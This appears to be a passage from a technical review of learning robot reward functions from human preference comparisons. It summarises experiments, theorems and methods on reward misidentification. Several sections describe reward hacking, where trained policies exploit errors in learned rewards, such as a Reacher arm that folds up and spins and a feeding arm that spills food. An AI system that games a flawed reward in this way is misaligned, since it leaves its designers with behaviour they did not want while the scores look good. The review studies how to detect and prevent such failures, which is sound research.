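The study covers two other main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm has to rub a spot on a person's arm without pressing too hard. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on a known true reward, then replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to produce trajectories ranging from good to bad. A program compared every possible pair, which gave 780 comparisons from 40 trajectories, 7,140 from 120, and 52,326 from 324. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a person would need 44 to 73 hours to answer the largest set.

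A neural network learned the reward from these answers, and a policy then trained on that reward for a million steps. The table shows the reward's accuracy on 1,770 held-out comparisons and the policy's true return, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Held-out accuracy | True return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | −13.3 | 4% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | −11.9 | 5% |
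| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | True reward instead | – | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | −153.0 | 6% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | −45.4 | 44% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True reward instead | – | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | −56.6 | 0% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | −68.0 | 0.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | −47.2 | 1.3% |
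| Itch Scratching | True reward instead | – | 248.4 | 97% |

The learned reward became more accurate with more data on every task, but only the feeding policy improved much. The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin, and its true return was lowest when it had the most comparisons to learn from. The scratching robot learned to turn the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

A policy can also be poor because reinforcement learning failed to optimise a good reward. To rule this out, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. With the largest set of comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on all three tasks (277 against 124 for feeding). Policy training had therefore worked, and the problem was the learned reward.

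In the same test on Cheetah, the running robot, however, the reward learned from 52,326 comparisons correctly scored the expert policy higher, so the learned policy's weakness came from reinforcement learning. Cheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as a direct input. Misidentification is evidently less of a problem when one visible quantity explains the answers.

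The very large number of comparisons is somewhat misleading, because a teacher who answers all 52,326 pairs without error has only ranked 324 trajectories, which takes about 2,240 bits. Ranking the smallest set takes about 159 bits. More pairs from the same trajectories soon add no new information, and they can't cover kinds of behaviour that the trajectories lack. RAPL's success rate fell from about 70% to about 45% when its rankings were cut from 150 to 25, but in Reacher, collecting 67 times as many answers did not produce a usable policy.

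A reward model can also have high accuracy while being badly wrong about one trajectory. The 1,770 held-out comparisons are all the pairs among 60 trajectories, so each trajectory appears in 59 of them. A model could get all 59 wrong for one trajectory and still score 96.7%. If the model wrongly rates that trajectory above all the others, the policy will learn to imitate it.

### Distractors, noise and hidden information

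Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions separately, starting with *distractor features*, inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher these include the angles and speeds of the joints. Removing all of them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the learned reward's main error there was in how it used the distance from spoon to mouth, which does affect the true reward.

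The tests of noisy answers used simulated teachers with four of the failings from *B-Pref*: random choice by the Bradley-Terry probabilities, short-sightedness, skipped pairs and a 10% error rate. Policies got much worse, while the learned rewards' held-out accuracy stayed high. The rewards learned from the teachers that chose randomly or skipped pairs were at least as accurate as the one learned from perfect answers, yet they produced far worse policies.

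The random teacher mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, so even a small share of errors can do harm. More comparisons from this teacher seemed to make the policy worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed. Skipping had been harmless in *B-Pref*, where questions continued throughout training. Here the robot learned from a fixed set, and a teacher who skips pairs of bad trajectories gives the reward model little information about which bad behaviour is worst.

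Hiding information had the largest effect. When the learned reward for the feeding task lacked information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. The arm brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted inputs reached 99% when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model needed the missing information. With full information, the learned reward led to 97% success in this experiment but 60% in the main results, so outcomes evidently vary a good deal between training set-ups.

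In Itch Scratching, more comparisons, a larger network, perfect answers, full information and no distractors still did not produce a robot that could scratch. The true reward requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force, all at once. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had just occurred. This helps only if a designer already knows which combination of events matters, but teachers are asked for comparisons because nobody has specified that combination.

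### How training leads the policy away from the comparisons

Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, but some of the highest predictions are errors about behaviours that the comparisons didn't cover. The more extensively the algorithm searches, the more likely it is to find these errors.

With the spinning arm, a small error in the learned reward becomes a large one. In the recorded runs, joint speed was very weakly correlated with high reward. Suppose the model learned to add 0.05 per unit of joint speed. At a recorded speed of 4, this adds 0.2 to the reward, too little to change many predicted answers. If a new policy spins at a speed of 100, the term adds 5 at every step and outweighs the penalty for missing the target.

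Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations, where zero means they are equivalent. In the feeding task, they measured how far the rewards learned from noisy answers and from perfect answers were from the true reward. The noisy reward was closer than the perfect-answer reward in the situations used for the preference comparisons (0.136 against 0.165), but further away in the situations that the trained policies reached (0.164 against 0.130). A designer who tested both rewards on the original comparison data would have wrongly picked the noisy one.

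Trying to keep the policy near familiar behaviour made the results worse. The researchers trained a network to tell the original trajectories from the policy's new ones, and used it to penalise unfamiliar behaviour. The network stayed fixed while the policy kept learning, and the policy apparently came to exploit the network's errors too.

Asking about new behaviour as it appears seems more promising, and it kept Christiano and colleagues' Pong player from going wrong. But when Tien and colleagues tried it for 50 rounds, adding ten trajectories from the latest policy each time, the policy stayed poor even though held-out error stayed very low. They describe this test as preliminary. The program compared each new trajectory with all the original ones, which required 445 answers per round and more than 22,000 in total, even with the smallest original set.

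### What the theory guarantees

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a substitute for the true reward *unhackable* if raising the expected return under it can never lower the expected true return. They show that leaving out some terms of the true reward or ignoring fine distinctions usually fails to produce such a substitute. A robot can therefore do worse by the teacher's standards while improving on a learned reward that captures most of what the teacher wants.

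Other theorems concern how many answers a robot needs. Two recent ones come from work on language models, but their mathematics also applies to the weighted sums of features in the driving studies.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a fixed pool of pairs. As before, $\psi$ is the difference in features between the two options of a pair, and $w$ is the teacher's true weights. They bound the number of answers that their algorithm needs before it can, with high probability, predict the preferred option in every pair. Apart from start-up costs and logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

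$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\ \max_{\psi}\ \frac{\psi^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}\psi}{(w\cdot\psi)^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of questions that goes to each pair, and $H(\lambda)$ measures how much information those questions give about the weights. The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about a pair, and the denominator is the square of its true gap in return. The pair with the largest ratio determines how many questions are needed. With one pair and one feature, a gap of 1 gives a ratio of about 5, and a gap of 0.1 gives about 400, so near-ties take up most of the questions.

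Earlier methods chose questions to reduce uncertainty about every pair, including pairs whose answer was already clear. Zhao and Jun also propose a simple rule that selects the pair whose answer is furthest from being settled. They analyse a case with $d$ separate features, where one has a small weight $\epsilon$ and the others have weight 1. Their rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ answers, compared with $d/\epsilon^2$ for the older approach. With ten features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 110 answers compared with 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

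No method that is reliable on every problem of this kind can improve on $\rho^*$ by more than a constant factor, provided the gaps in return are bounded. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The features are known.
- The reward is exactly a weighted sum of them.
- The teacher's answers follow the assumed probabilities.
- No pair is an exact tie.

The constants are also far too large for planning how many answers to collect. For four features, 100 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives roughly half a million answers for the start-up phase alone, whereas people in the driving studies gave 15 to 150.

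The guarantee covers only the pairs in the pool. If every pair shows the spoon in front of the face, the reward $-x$ correctly predicts the preference in each one and so meets the theorem's definition of success. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the system trained on it.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, do prove a limit on the reward lost through bad choices. In each round, their algorithm receives a situation and picks two actions. The teacher compares them only if the algorithm's uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold. Ignoring logarithms, the number of questions is at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best action and any worse one. Doubling the number of features or halving the gap quadruples this bound.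 The total reward lost is at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta$, however long the algorithm runs.

This algorithm would probably catch the feeding error if its features included both $x$ and $|x|$. It adds a bonus to actions whose reward is uncertain, so it would tend to choose positions behind the head and then request feedback on them. A real robot would have to try those movements next to a person, or at least simulate them. The proof also assumes a known set of features, a linear reward and a gap that is never zero, and the threshold depends on that gap, which a designer would not normally know. Each round is also a separate choice, whereas a robot's action changes the situation it faces next.

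### Finding the confusion in stored data

If the stored trajectories contain a few cases that separate the right reward from the wrong one, an algorithm can look for them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks with misleading clues. In some of them, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Stored trajectories that go straight to the goal end with calm water, so a reward model may learn to assign high reward to calm water. The agent could then earn its reward by standing still anywhere.

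IMPEC sorts the stored trajectories into one ranked list. It chooses the next trajectory by how much its place in the list is expected to reveal about the reward, then finds that place with a few comparisons. Placing a trajectory among 63 others takes about six answers if each one halves the remaining range. Its position then implies the results of all 63 comparisons, because a complete set of pairwise answers is highly redundant.

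With the same number of answers, IMPEC had the highest average return on five of the six tasks. On a task that involved crossing a row of lava, it scored 17.7, compared with 13.3 for ordinary information gain and 8.7 for standard preference learning. The scores differed mainly because some methods learned the misleading clue in more of their runs. Each method had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence not particularly strong. Information gain and volume removal on individual pairs were often indistinguishable from standard preference learning.

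Sorting also allows one wrong answer to produce many wrong labels. Suppose the new trajectory is better than all 63 others, but the teacher gives the wrong answer when the algorithm compares it with the middle one. Even if every later answer is correct, the new trajectory ends up just below the middle one, and 32 of the 63 implied labels are wrong. The experiments used little noise, so they don't show how well IMPEC would work with real people. The method also cannot help with feeding if no stored run goes behind the head.

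### Asking for reasons

A teacher who says why one behaviour is better can rule out wrong explanations directly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. The teacher always prefers the large box, so a reward for redness fits the answers as well as a reward for size.

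Their method, ReCouPLe, attaches a short reason to the comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the task description and the reason into two lists of numbers, $\theta$ and $u$. A trainable encoder turns each trajectory into a list $\phi$ of the same length, and the trajectory's return is $\phi\cdot\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

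$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training requires the first part to predict the teacher's answer by itself. The stricter of two versions also adds a penalty when the remainder contributes different amounts to the two trajectories' returns.

Suppose $u = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$. One encoder separates the two boxes by $(0, 3)$ and another by $(2.25, 0)$. Both give the large red box a lead of 1.8 in return, so the ordinary training loss is the same for both. With the first encoder, the part along the reason gives no lead, so it predicts the teacher's answer with 50% probability, for a loss of 0.69, and the remainder incurs a penalty. With the second, the part along the reason predicts the teacher's answer with 86% probability, for a loss of 0.15 and no penalty.

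This was tested on simulated tasks with a large and a small cube. In training, the larger cube was always red in picking tasks and blue in placing tasks. The colours were then swapped. Before the swap, rewards learned without reasons were right on at least 95% of comparisons.

| Training data (1,000 comparisons per task) | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 83% |
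| Both tasks, no reasons | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, reasons for 25% of comparisons | 78% | 94% |
| Both tasks, reasons for all comparisons | 82% | 94% |

A quarter of the reasons gave most of the benefit. For picking, 200 comparisons with reasons trained a more accurate reward than 2,000 without (73% against 69%), though for placing they did slightly worse (75% against 77%). With camera images, a reward trained on picking alone was right only 17% of the time after the swap, so it had mostly learned colour. Training on four tasks with reasons raised this to 96%.

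The reason is probably not enough by itself. The encoder must learn what "larger" looks like from the comparisons, and if every larger cube is red, it can represent redness along that direction and still achieve a low loss. In these experiments, the same reason applied to red cubes in one task and blue cubes in another, which ruled out colour as its meaning. Hwang and colleagues report results with reasons only when several tasks were trained together. An owner who teaches one task with one misleading pattern may gain less.

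A program supplied all the answers and reasons in these tests. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected them from people, who compared paths of a simulated off-road vehicle in 350 questions and ticked reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons, and the policy trained on the task's own reward plus a small share of the learned reward.

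At the smaller of two shares, adding reasons to choices raised success from 67% to 73%, and the rate at which three people preferred the vehicle's paths in a blind test rose from 33% to 65%. But a simple penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards did about as well without any reasons, with 75% success and a preference rate of 68%. At the larger share, the penalty without reasons did better on both measures than reasons without the penalty, and adding reasons to the penalty lowered success from 82% to 73%. The study did not test misleading correlations, so it doesn't contradict the colour results, but it suggests trying the penalty, which needs no extra feedback, before asking people for more.

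IMPEC adds no human time per answer, but asking for reasons does. Neither study of reasons reports how long they took. Torne and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate: judging one more criterion for a pair of videos took about 54% as long as an overall comparison. If giving a reason takes as long as judging one more criterion, explaining every answer adds 54% to the teacher's time, and explaining a quarter of them adds about 14%. The percentage increase would be smaller on a physical robot, because most of the time goes into carrying out the behaviours.

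### Checking a reward before trusting it

Most projects would start by measuring accuracy on held-out answers, but this is the weakest check. It leaves fewer answers for training, and it is imprecise when few are held out. Nayak and colleagues held back 10% of their 350 questions. If a reward model predicts 32 of 35 answers correctly, its true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. Even when accuracy is precisely measured at 97%, the policy can almost never succeed, as the Reacher result shows.

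Inspecting the reward model requires no answers from the teacher. One technique calculates how much the predicted reward changes with each input. In the feeding task, the effect of moving the spoon on the predicted reward should reverse when the spoon passes the mouth, but Tien and colleagues found that it stayed nearly constant. However, they knew the true reward and had already watched the robot fail. Michaud, Gleave and Russell warn in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) that such methods can reveal problems but may also miss them and give a false sense of security.

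Comparisons that deliberately break a suspected pattern are more informative. A reward model that is right on 60% of colour-swapped pairs will get about eight of 20 wrong. The designer often knows the correct answers to such pairs, so doesn't need to ask the teacher. Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy on comparisons unlike the training data and policy success, although they compared only four methods on those tasks. However, someone has to suspect colour first. A teacher's reasons could help, because if the teacher mentions only size, the designer can try varying everything else.

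The most direct test of a learned reward is to train a policy on the finished reward and watch how it behaves. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that this policy should start from scratch. Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it, but that policy may behave well even if a new policy could not learn the task from the final reward. McKinney and colleagues found such failures in simple and continuous control tasks, and their severity depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories. Retraining takes computing or robot time but requires no more answers from people.

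Someone then has to judge the new policy, ideally by comparing its runs with the best behaviour recorded so far. A misidentified reward predicts with near certainty that the teacher will prefer the new runs, so a few contrary answers are enough to show that it is wrong. Gross failures usually appear within a few runs. For example, a feeding policy that succeeds 60% of the time has a 92% chance of failing at least once in five.

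Rare failures take longer to find. To be 95% confident that a policy misbehaves in fewer than 5% of runs, the teacher has to watch 59 runs and see no failure. This takes three to five minutes with short simulated clips. On a real arm, at the pace Tian and colleagues collected rankings, it takes nearly two and a half hours, almost three times as long as collecting the 20 rankings used to teach the arm its new grip. If the check finds a fault, the new answers can help correct the reward, but the policy trained on the corrected reward may go wrong somewhere else, so the teacher has to watch 59 new runs.
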